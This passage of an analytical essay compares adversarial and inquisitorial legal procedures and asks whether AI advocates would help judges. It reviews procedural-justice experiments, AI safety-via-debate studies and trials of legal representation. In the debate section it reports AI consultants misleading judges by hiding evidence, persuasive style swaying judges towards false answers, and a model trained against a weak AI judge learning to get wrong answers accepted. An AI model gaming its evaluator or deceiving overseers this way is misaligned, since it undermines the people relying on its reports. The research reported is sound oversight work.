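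The decision-maker, called a "referee", stayed passive in the adversarial version but ran the investigation in the inquisitorial version, where the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The party who should lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew something discrediting. The researchers varied how much the party who should win, "Mr. Right", knew about it.

In one condition, only Mr. Wrong had this information. Similarly, the landlord of the damp flat might have an email in which a plumber blames a cracked pipe, while the tenant doesn't know that a plumber ever looked at it. In this condition, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more often and produced more accurate decisions.

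In the other condition, Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, as if the tenant had once seen the plumber photographing the pipe. The result reversed, and the adversarial procedure revealed more and was more accurate.

A likely explanation is that a party with a clue to the hidden facts can ask a precise question that would not occur to a judge, but only if that party controls the questioning. A party with no such clue gains little from that control, and a judge who can press both sides may do better. On this evidence, neither procedure is more accurate in general, and the better choice depends on how much each party knows about what the other is hiding.

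AI advocates might change which condition people are in. Even if the tenant never saw a plumber, the tenant's advocate could know that landlords usually keep contractors' reports, and could ask for all of them. This general knowledge is weaker than a clue about the particular flat, and an investigating AI judge would have it too. The advantage of having an advocate would therefore come mainly from what the tenant had told the advocate but not the judge.

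### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither procedure reveals the decisive fact, and the referee still has to decide. Block and Parker studied these cases in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (working paper 2000, final version 2004), using part of the data from the same experiment. They wanted to test Shin's argument that a passive judge can learn from silence by considering which party was better placed to find proof.

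Guerra and colleagues report that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, the inquisitorial referees made the more accurate decisions, which is the opposite of what Shin's model predicts. These referees never heard the fact, but they may have learned something from how the parties answered their questions.

Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the disputed money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model had suggested. Because one side in this experiment deserved to lose, an equal split of £600 would always give £300 to the wrong party, even though it can look fair. A referee who awards everything to one side and is right 60 percent of the time would give the wrong party only £240 on average, though some deserving parties would get nothing. Splitting the money also rewards concealment, because a landlord who hides the plumber's email keeps half of what the tenant should have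 received.

### Competing experts

A judge or juror often cannot assess a technical claim and has to decide whom to believe. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had experimental subjects act as competing experts and as jurors who listened to them. The experts told the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions, although game theory predicted that jurors would learn nothing useful from experts with opposite interests.

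However, competition helped some jurors less than others. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a later experiment, compared more and less sophisticated subjects on easy and difficult problems. Competing testimony alone did not bring the less sophisticated subjects up to the level of the others. This is a serious limitation for any system in which ordinary people would judge arguments between expert advocates, because the people who most need the experts' help may benefit least from the competition.

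In an experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, a decision-maker received a message either from one informed person or from two equally well-informed people with conflicting interests. Senders could misreport what they knew, but only at a cost. Adding a competing sender did not improve decisions, and it left the senders worse off. This is discouraging because Emons and Fluet's model had suggested that hearing a second partisan could reduce the money wasted on exaggeration, although the two set-ups differ in several ways.

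These findings do not necessarily contradict each other. Subjects who tell the truth when theory predicts they will lie may be honest out of habit or conscience, and competition works better when some people behave that way. AI advocates may not share this habit. In Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment, the single sender also had an interest in the outcome, so the experiment tested whether two partisans are better than one, not whether either arrangement is better than a neutral expert.

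### Which procedure people think is fairer

The evidence on perceived fairness was more favourable to advocates from the start. Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975) includes an experiment based on a fictional case of business espionage. The researchers led some participants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest unsure. They then tried the participants under an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure and announced a verdict. Diamond and Zeisel report that both the accused and the observers favoured the adversarial procedure.

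People might prefer advocates only because they expect to benefit from having one. Thibaut and Walker addressed this possibility with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position. They asked some subjects to choose a procedure before learning which side of a dispute they would be on. These subjects preferred the adversarial procedure too.

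An adversarial trial differs from an investigation in several ways at once, so LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tried to find out which differences mattered. Ninety-nine male undergraduates who believed they were innocent went through a trial, and another 124 students watched. LaTour compared four arrangements:

- one investigator for the whole case
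- two investigators
- two attorneys, with one assigned to the defendant
- two attorneys, with the defendant choosing his own.

The defendants were significantly more satisfied than under a single investigator only when there were two attorneys, one of them was on the defendant's side, and the defendant could freely choose an attorney. For the observers, having two attorneys instead of one was the only change that made a significant difference. If people react the same way to AI advocates, a government that gives everyone the same compulsory advocate might satisfy the public more than it satisfies the people who have to use it. LaTour's subjects were also happier with the procedure when the defendant was found innocent.

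Later experiments asked about truth and justice separately. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports two studies covering civil and criminal disputes. In the first, people thought the adversarial system produced less truth than the inquisitorial system but more justice. The second study varied the outcome of the case. Litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system produced depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not.

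This dependence is a problem if a fair procedure is meant to help people accept a decision they dislike. Before the hearing, the landlord and tenant may both welcome having advocates, but one of them will probably lose. An average rating could hide a large difference between a satisfied winner and a loser who distrusts the process.

In 2020, Sevier asked 198 American adults to read about a woman who sued a drug company because its antibiotic had apparently made her ill. In the adversarial version, the parties called witnesses and cross-examined each other's. In the inquisitorial version, the judge called and questioned everyone, and the parties could ask only minor clarifying questions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the inquisitorial procedure higher for truth (5.13 versus 4.62) and the adversarial procedure higher for justice (5.08 versus 3.67).

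The two procedures differed almost three times as much on justice as on truth, yet participants rated them about equally legitimate (4.97 and 4.98). Statistical analysis suggested that the inquisitorial procedure gained legitimacy because participants found its witnesses more credible and so expected a more accurate decision. Participants thought the adversarial procedure gave the parties more control, respect and chance to persuade, and it appeared to gain legitimacy because they therefore expected a more just decision.

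These ratings of truth show only which procedure participants believed was more accurate. The participants read a description of a trial, and nobody checked a verdict against what the antibiotic had really done. Their beliefs could easily be wrong, as Block and colleagues' reversal illustrates. These beliefs still matter, because people may be less willing to accept decisions from a court they consider inaccurate.

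People also want different things from different stages of a case. In another of Sevier's experiments, 300 participants considered the case of a driver accused of hitting a child. They rated the importance of truth at 5.46 and justice at 4.91 for the stage that decides liability, but truth at 4.14 and justice at 5.69 for the stage that decides punishment. A further experiment with 339 Americans suggested that people are more willing to accept a court's authority when its procedure suits the purpose of the case. By this reasoning, a tenant might want an inspector to find the source of the damp, but an advocate to argue over how much rent to refund.

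### Voice, control or familiarity

The preference for adversarial procedure has at least three possible explanations. People may want a voice, meaning a chance to tell their side to someone who will listen. They may want control over which evidence the judge sees. Or, since many of the subjects were American, they may like the kind of trial they already know.

Most of the experiments cannot separate the effect of voice from that of control, because the procedure that lets parties tell their side also lets them choose the evidence. Sevier's 2020 study averaged answers to questions about control, respect and the ability to persuade the judge into a single score. LaTour's results suggest that people were satisfied because they had the opportunity to present evidence, which could involve either voice or control.

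One of Thibaut and Walker's experiments offers some evidence against the idea that control makes a procedure seem fair. They kept the adversarial procedure but made the judge either very active or very passive. They expected people facing an active judge to feel less in control, but the judge's behaviour had no effect on how just the procedure seemed. Sevier also cites research by William Austin and Joyce Tobiasen, who found that people consider inquisitorial procedures just as fair if they believe officials carry them out reasonably. An arbiter who asks questions need not seem unfair, provided the parties still get a proper hearing.

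Psychologists have also suggested that voice matters because people learn about their standing from it. *Procedural and interactional justice* (Laxminarayan, Henrichs and Pemberton, 2012) describes the "group-value model", which holds that people value belonging to a group and look for signs of acceptance in how an authority treats them, such as respect, neutrality and reasons to trust the authority. If this is right, a tenant who thinks the judge is not interested will gain little from being able to speak. An AI advocate might then present the tenant's case very well without giving the tenant much sense of having been heard, although these experiments did not test that.

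The evidence conflicts on whether familiarity explains which procedure people prefer. Thibaut and Walker repeated one of their comparisons with students in the United States, England, France and Germany. Students in all four countries preferred the adversarial procedure, even though the French and German students' own system was supposedly inquisitorial. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed, but they thought some of the book's inquisitorial conditions were "only parodies of the real world". In European courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. A French student could therefore reject the laboratory version and still be content with French courts.

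Anderson and Otto (2003), whose work Sevier summarises, got a different result when they compared Americans with Dutch people. Each group preferred the system used in its own country, adversarial for the Americans and inquisitorial for the Dutch, and thought it fairer. Familiarity could explain this, but so could differences in how well the courts work in each country or in how much people trust officials.

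Cohn, White and Sanders (2000), in *Distributive and procedural justice in seven nations*, asked people in seven countries to judge two stories. Impartiality mattered more in one story and voice in the other. The results from neither story supported the researchers' hypothesis about cultural differences. So even if familiarity explains part of people's preference for a whole legal system, it may explain less about whether they value being heard or being treated impartially.

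All of these studies used imaginary or staged disputes. Laxminarayan and colleagues surveyed people involved in real cases, including 101 victims of serious crime in the Netherlands, which has a mainly inquisitorial system, and 68 in New South Wales, which has an adversarial one. The victims rated how far they could express their feelings during the process on a scale from one to five. The Dutch average was 3.11 and the Australian average was 2.27. Dutch victims also felt that officials had taken more account of their views, with an average of 2.92 against 2.29. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how favourable the outcome was.

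This reverses the usual laboratory result, but crime victims are in an unusual position. An adversarial criminal trial is between the state and the defendant, so the victim has no advocate and may appear only as a witness whom the defence wants to discredit. Among the few victims who had dealt with the defence counsel, 21 of 22 in New South Wales and eight of 16 in the Netherlands said they had faced improper questions. Dutch judges usually let witnesses tell their story in their own words, and Dutch victims can also join the case to claim compensation. An adversarial procedure may therefore give the parties a strong voice but give little voice to other people the case affects.

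The two groups of victims were not closely matched. Nearly half the Australian cases involved sexual assault, compared with about an eighth of the Dutch ones. Victim support agencies helped recruit the Australians, while the Dutch had contact with a compensation fund. Only 22 percent of the Dutch victims who received the questionnaire completed it. The survey found no significant difference in perceived accuracy, but it measured this with a single question about how well the police had investigated, not whether the court reached the right verdict.

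Dutch criminal defendants named concerns beyond voice and control. For *Speaking of Justice*, Ansems, van den Bos and Mak interviewed 100 defendants without giving them a prepared list to rate, and a large majority raised the subject of fairness themselves. The six things that mattered most to them were voice, accuracy, neutrality, due consideration, how officials treated them and the information on which decisions rested. An advocate can help with voice and some of the information, but neutrality and due consideration have to come from whoever makes the decision.

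## Do opposing AI advocates help a judge reach the right answer?

Few of the experiments with people checked whether the judge's decision was right. Experiments on AI debate nearly always check this, because researchers want to know whether people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI that knows more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge who knows less picks the winner. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. At that point they had tested the idea only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

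This kind of debate resembles an adversarial procedure with a passive arbiter. Researchers usually take a question with one right answer and one wrong answer, and assign each debater a different answer to defend. The debaters, often two copies of the same model, argue for a few rounds, and then the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

To test whether debate helps, researchers have some judges answer alone and others use a "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when this happens.

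A consultancy is a lot like a hearing where only one side has an advocate. In housing court, a landlord's attorney may present a well-organised case and meet little opposition, and the judge has to guess what the attorney left out. But a tenant without a lawyer can at least say something, while in a consultancy nobody speaks for the other answer. A consultant is also very different from a neutral investigator, so if debate beats consultancy, two advocates are better than one but could still be worse than an inquisitorial judge.

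### When only the debaters can read the file

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a software tool marked the quotations that actually appeared there. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

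| Condition | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Judge with the whole story | at least 89 | 92.5 |

The bottom row comes closest to an investigating arbiter with a complete file. Its human figure comes from an earlier study of the same kind of question. People who heard a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story. For AI judges, the gap was about 17 points. On this evidence, hearing two advocates is a good substitute when the judge can't read the file, but it is no better than reading it.

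After a debate, judges most often erred because the debater on the right side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. After a consultancy, the most common cause was the judge's failure to get the key quotations out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier study in which human consultants often misled the judge in a similar way, by obscuring the relevant evidence, as a landlord's attorney does by never mentioning the plumber's email. Khan and colleagues also let some judges question the debaters between rounds, which made no difference to accuracy.

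The software that checked quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The software built into the experiment the economists' assumption that parties can hide evidence but not forge it.

### When the judge can see everything too

Advocates help much less when they have no hidden text to reveal. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But when they could see everything the debaters could, debate gave them little or no advantage over working alone. When only the debaters could read a text, judges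 did better with debate than without it, but no better than judges who could read the text themselves.

Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They therefore ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer. Judges believed it about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In the debate version, one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. Compared with consultancy, judges did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong. An opponent may therefore be most useful against an advocate who is sincere but mistaken, such as one whose client believes the laundry caused the damp.

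Tests with newer models have given clearer results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave weaker AI judges a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer. The stronger model defended the answer, and in the debate condition a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger model and judge, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

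In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. One judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It seems to have summarised the two speeches instead.

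Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so it was closer to a reviewer than to an advocate. These results support giving a judge a competent second opinion more than they support using two opposing advocates.

### Claims people already have opinions about

Judges usually have some opinion about a dispute before they hear it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In each session, the participant gave an answer, heard either an AI debate or a single AI consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite relevant scientific sources.

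Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Sceptics gained about as much from debate as everyone else, but they also did somewhat better after consultancy, so for them the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

In the consultancy results, the truth had some advantage even without an opposing advocate, but a single AI system still often persuaded judges to abandon the right answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, compared with 51 percent for judges who began with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one.

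Across all the consultancies in Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were right about 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and about 37 percent of the time when it was wrong. In real disputes, one side may deserve to win more often than the other. If only that side has an advocate, judges can be right fairly often on average even though most people with good cases on the other side lose. Suppose landlords always have an advocate, tenants never do, and landlords deserve to win 80 percent of cases. At the same rates, judges would be right about 75 percent of the time, which is better than the 70 percent they achieved with debate. But tenants who deserved to win would lose 63 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for landlords who deserved to win.

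In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and a larger group of 507 people, spread over several versions of the experiment. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, and nobody had a text to quote from. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

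Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Only the first change was statistically significant. The changes differ by 19 points, but the final scores differ by only about 9 because the debate group started 10 points lower. It's encouraging that debate corrected more beliefs than it spoiled, but 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing, and that is too low to rely on when a tenant could lose their home.

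When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups of judges who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

AI judges had more varied results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so hearing the debaters could do little to improve their accuracy and more to reduce it. Rahman and colleagues had found a better result with AI judges that took on the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants, which reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates.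 Whether advocates make an AI judge more accurate seems to depend on what the judge already knows and how well it can evaluate an argument. A government would need to test both on the kind of dispute it had in mind.

### Does the more persuasive side win?

Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model select the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancies, where only one AI argues to the judge, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. If these results hold generally, better AI advocates would improve accuracy when both sides have one and reduce it when only one side does.

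The judges in that study could rely on checked quotations, but persuasion can also work through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories, with two AI debaters accusing different suspects in each debate. All the debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early point so that it framed the rest, using a lot of jargon, reasoning fallaciously or saying more. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

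The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. There were too few data to tell which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues tested the tricks on AI judges beforehand and kept only those that changed at least one judge's verdict, so the 8.6-point shift may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But they did not tailor the tricks to the individual judge, as an advocate who had studied the judge's past decisions could. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to rule for that side.

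Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The difference may come from the stories themselves. Speaking order was fixed within each story, with the true side going first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second two may have been harder to solve. If speaking order did cause the difference, that would be a serious problem for any debate. No group of judges read the stories without a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helped overall.

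Judges might do better if they were told to focus on physical evidence. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. Careful people may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to reach the right verdict, so telling a judge to look at the moisture readings might not produce the same improvement, but it would be easy to try.

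*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) reports that a persuasive style could also sway AI judges towards a false answer in short debates between open models. Training that rewards a model for winning is more worrying. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model gradually learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. When they added a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best score on new problems was also slightly higher, at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic.

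But this worked only after they limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues think training for debate will probably lead a debater to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. A limit of up to 150 words was enough here, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Companies that train AI advocates on the cases they win would apply much the same pressure, and a court might need to set its own limits.

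### AI lawyers in simulated trials

Simulated trials, which seem the most direct test, have so far provided little evidence about whether opposing AI advocates make judgments more accurate. *AgentCourt*, which the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists among the early systems, has opposing AI lawyers learn by arguing mock cases. *ASP2LJ* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that its lawyers became better at arguing and at predicting judgments after practising against each other. But predictions are scored against what a real court decided, so a system could predict perfectly while reproducing every mistake the court made.

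*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared simulated trials with real ones. In one case, the AI defence lawyer gave a fuller and better reasoned defence than the human lawyer, who had not recommended a sentence. In another, the AI prosecutor asked leading questions, and the AI judge failed to apply basic rules about whether evidence was lawful. The lawyers in this simulation may have improved faster than the judge, which is a problem if accuracy depends on someone keeping the advocates in check.

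AI jurors also showed some familiar weaknesses in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026). Their early impressions tended to stick, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire. The study tested statements by defendants, not arguments between opposing lawyers.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI prosecutor and an AI defence lawyer read the same case and propose facts and laws, linking each fact to a passage in the text. A logic program then works out which of the proposed laws apply, so the final decision about the law isn't made by anyone who could be swayed by how an argument is presented. Jargon and length should not affect the program. It would still depend on the AI lawyers to pick out the right facts, and it could not detect whether a witness in the file was lying.

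### What the debates leave out

A personal advocate's job differs from a debater's in ways that could make real judges more or less accurate than these experiments suggest. One difference is that exactly one of the two answers in each debate is right, whereas the damp in the flat could come partly through the wall and partly from the laundry. A judge who has to choose between two advocates may never hear that possibility, because neither gains by raising it.

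The debaters also start with the same story, sources or knowledge and don't have to find anything more. This meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition that both parties have the same information. The experiments therefore leave out the search for evidence, which was Dewatripont and Tirole's main reason for hiring partisans. They also leave out private information, which determined which procedure worked better in Block and colleagues' experiment.

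Two copies of one model have roughly equal skill, but advocates in real disputes often won't. The copies may also share blind spots. If the model wrongly treats a certain kind of wall as waterproof, neither copy is likely to correct the other, so the judge probably won't hear that mistake challenged.

The last difference concerns honesty. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters' training tends to make models honest, and that debate might not work with deceptive ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held. This helps a judge, because an advocate will tend to argue badly for a case it doubts. But a company selling personal advocates would have a good commercial reason to train this weakness away, since it doesn't benefit the client.

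## What happens when one side has the better advocate?

The two sides in a real dispute are rarely equal, unlike the matched copies in AI debates. A landlord may have an advocate when the tenant has none, which is a gap in representation. If both have advocates but the landlord's is better, there is an advocate quality gap if that difference changes results when the merits are the same. Personal AI could shrink the gap in representation quickly, because a basic advocate would cost very little to run. But it could leave the quality gap in place or widen it if the landlord can afford a better advocate than the tenant can.

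### Having a lawyer or having none

*Disrupting the Eviction System* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83 percent of landlords in American eviction courts have a lawyer, while hardly any tenants do. Tenants with lawyers usually do better, but this alone is weak evidence that the lawyers made the difference. Lawyers may pick the promising cases, and tenants who manage to find a lawyer may be more organised. Randomly assigning lawyers avoids this problem because it makes the two groups' cases about equally strong on average.

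*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports the first randomised trial of this kind in New York City's Housing Court. Of the tenants with lawyers, 22 percent had a final judgment against them, compared with 51 percent of those without.

*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a more recent trial that found a similar effect, but one that depended on tenants getting help with overdue rent. The trial offered lawyers to 307 randomly chosen tenants in Memphis, Tennessee, and compared them with 833 tenants who got no offer. Having a lawyer lowered the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by about 23 percentage points, from 61 percent. For the first part of the trial, the lawyers helped tenants get money from an emergency fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed in January 2023, the estimated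 reduction was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Lawyers could still delay an eviction, but eviction law there favours landlords, so they could probably do little else for tenants who couldn't pay the rent they owed. An AI advocate might find such a fund and fill in the forms as well as a lawyer could, but it would face the same limits once the money ran out.

Tenants still wanted the lawyers. After the fund closed, Caspi and Rafkin gave applicants real choices between a lawyer and various sums of cash. The average applicant would have needed $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what a lawyer cost. Forty-two percent preferred the lawyer to $1,000, although their average income was only about $1,400 a month. The most common reason was that a lawyer would reduce stress. That is a real benefit, but it makes demand for an advocate a poor measure of how much the advocate changes the result.

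Studies of whole cities agree with the successful trials, though they lacked random assignment. The economists Currie and Cassidy studied 727,703 New York cases, using the city's introduction of free lawyers in some postal districts before others (Princeton University, 2022). Tenants who gained a lawyer through the programme were 72 percent less likely to have an eviction warrant issued against them. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) found fewer default judgments, which courts typically enter against people who don't respond or turn up. This is encouraging for cheap AI advocates, since reminding a tenant of the hearing date and getting a reply filed on time take little skill.

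Other tenants may pay for these gains through higher rents, including those who never go to court and so never use the lawyer. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) estimate that listed rents in New York rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's start, and rose more where evictions had been more common.

### When a lawyer made no clear difference

Two other randomised trials found no clear benefit. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts, some brought by claimants and some by their former employers. Of 207 claimants who phoned a well-regarded student law clinic at Harvard, 78 were offered representation through a lottery. After weighting for the way the lottery worked, 76 percent of those with an offer won, compared with 72 percent of those without one, a difference that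 could easily be due to chance. The offer reliably slowed cases, from about 37 days to about 53, and some of those claimants were waiting for money they were entitled to.

The trial was too small to show that lawyers don't help. In the simplest analysis, an offer of representation could have done anything from lower the chance of winning by 6 percentage points to raise it by 16. About 39 percent of the people who weren't offered a representative found one elsewhere, which made the two groups harder to compare. Greiner and Pattanayak also estimated the effect of having a representative, rather than just being offered one, and the plausible range was from 14 points worse to 23 points better.

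They suggest several reasons for the result, and two bear directly on AI advocates. First, people who phone a clinic may be the ones who need it least. Among callers without an offer, those appealing a refusal won 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent statewide. An AI advocate that waits for its user to open an app could have the same problem. Second, the hearings were partly inquisitorial. An official had already collected the documents, and the judge questioned every witness first, so an unrepresented worker didn't have to know what to ask.

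The other null result comes from Massachusetts Housing Court. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes an experiment with 184 people facing eviction. Researchers offered 85 of them a lawyer for the whole case, and the other 99 a lawyer only for negotiation and mediation on the day of the hearing. Lawyers spent roughly ten more hours on each case in the first group, but people in that group were no more likely to keep their homes than people in the second.

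This court also employed a housing specialist who did part of an advocate's job. Before most cases reached the judge, the specialist looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. In a related trial in a Massachusetts District Court, the same researchers found that full representation did help tenants stay in their homes and reduce what they paid. But the lawyers there were also more confrontational, so either their tactics or the court could explain the difference.

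An advocate therefore probably matters most when the arbiter is passive. In the damp flat example, a tenant facing such a judge needs someone to explain that a moisture reading counts as proof, while a tenant whose court sends an inspector may not. This is closer to a good guess than a finding, because it rests on two small trials that each have other explanations.

### One city, two kinds of defence lawyer

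Giving everybody an advocate doesn't make the advocates equally good. The best evidence on how much quality matters comes from Philadelphia, where nearly all murder defendants are too poor to hire a lawyer. From April 1993, a court clerk sent every fifth such defendant to the public defender's office, and a judge appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to study 3,157 people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005, excluding those who could afford a lawyer or had incomplete records.

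Defendants didn't always keep the kind of lawyer they were first assigned. Only 59 percent of those assigned to public defenders still had them at the formal arraignment. The rest had often changed lawyers because the public defenders' office had a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness. About 16 percent of the defendants first assigned to other lawyers ended up with a public defender. If Anderson and Heaton had compared defendants by the kind of lawyer they ended up with, they might have been comparing easier cases with harder ones.

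They compared defendants by the kind of lawyer the clerk first assigned, then scaled up the difference (a method called instrumental variables). For example, 26.2 percent of defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those first assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 points. But the clerk's choice changed the kind of lawyer for only about 44 percent of defendants. If the whole gap came from them, actually having a public defender reduced their chance of a life sentence by 6.7 divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. Adjusting for age, criminal record and other differences raised the estimate to 16 points.

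In the adjusted estimates, a public defender lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 19 percent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent, and the expected time in prison by 24 percent, or about two and a half years. The evidence is much stronger for the effects on life sentences and prison time than for the effect on convictions. Without the adjustments, the conviction effect falls by about half and could be due to chance. It also fails a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes Anderson and Heaton examined.

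About four in five defendants were convicted of at least one charge, whether or not they were first assigned a public defender. But 38 percent of those first assigned to public defenders pleaded guilty to at least some charges, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Anderson and Heaton think the defenders may have persuaded more clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge, while appointed lawyers took similar cases to trial and lost.

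The appointed lawyers' pay gave them a reason to skimp on preparation. They received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. They earned nothing for extra hours spent interviewing witnesses. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could hire experts without asking a judge for the money. The better advocates in Philadelphia were therefore mostly those with more time and fewer reasons to skimp, and a designer of AI advocates could change both conditions. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for an AI advocate and pays for every minute of computing would be tempted to skimp as the appointed lawyers were.

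The advantage was large by the standards of the profession. Anderson and Heaton compare it with the effect of experience among randomly assigned public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, where Abrams and Yoon found that each extra year shortened sentences by 1.7 percent. The Philadelphia gap was about what one would expect between a new lawyer and one with 18 years of experience.

These results don't show which verdicts were correct, because the court records contain no independent account of who killed whom. The public defenders may have spared people undeserved sentences or helped murderers avoid deserved ones. Still, the results imply a minimum amount of error. Suppose each defendant either deserves a life sentence or doesn't. If 100 similar defendants could each go through the court once with each kind of lawyer, the number of life sentences would differ by about 16, so at least that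 many defendants would get the wrong sentence from one kind of lawyer or the other. The prosecutors, courts and law were the same for both groups, so the lawyers' quality affected accuracy as well as the distribution of results, though the records don't show whether better lawyers made sentences more or less accurate.

### Why the landlord keeps having the better one

Chance decided who got the better lawyer in Philadelphia, but usually the same kinds of people get the better one repeatedly. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which distinguishes "one-shotters", who go to court once or twice in a lifetime, from "repeat players", who go regularly. The tenant in the damp flat is a one-shotter, and a company that owns 500 flats is a repeat player.

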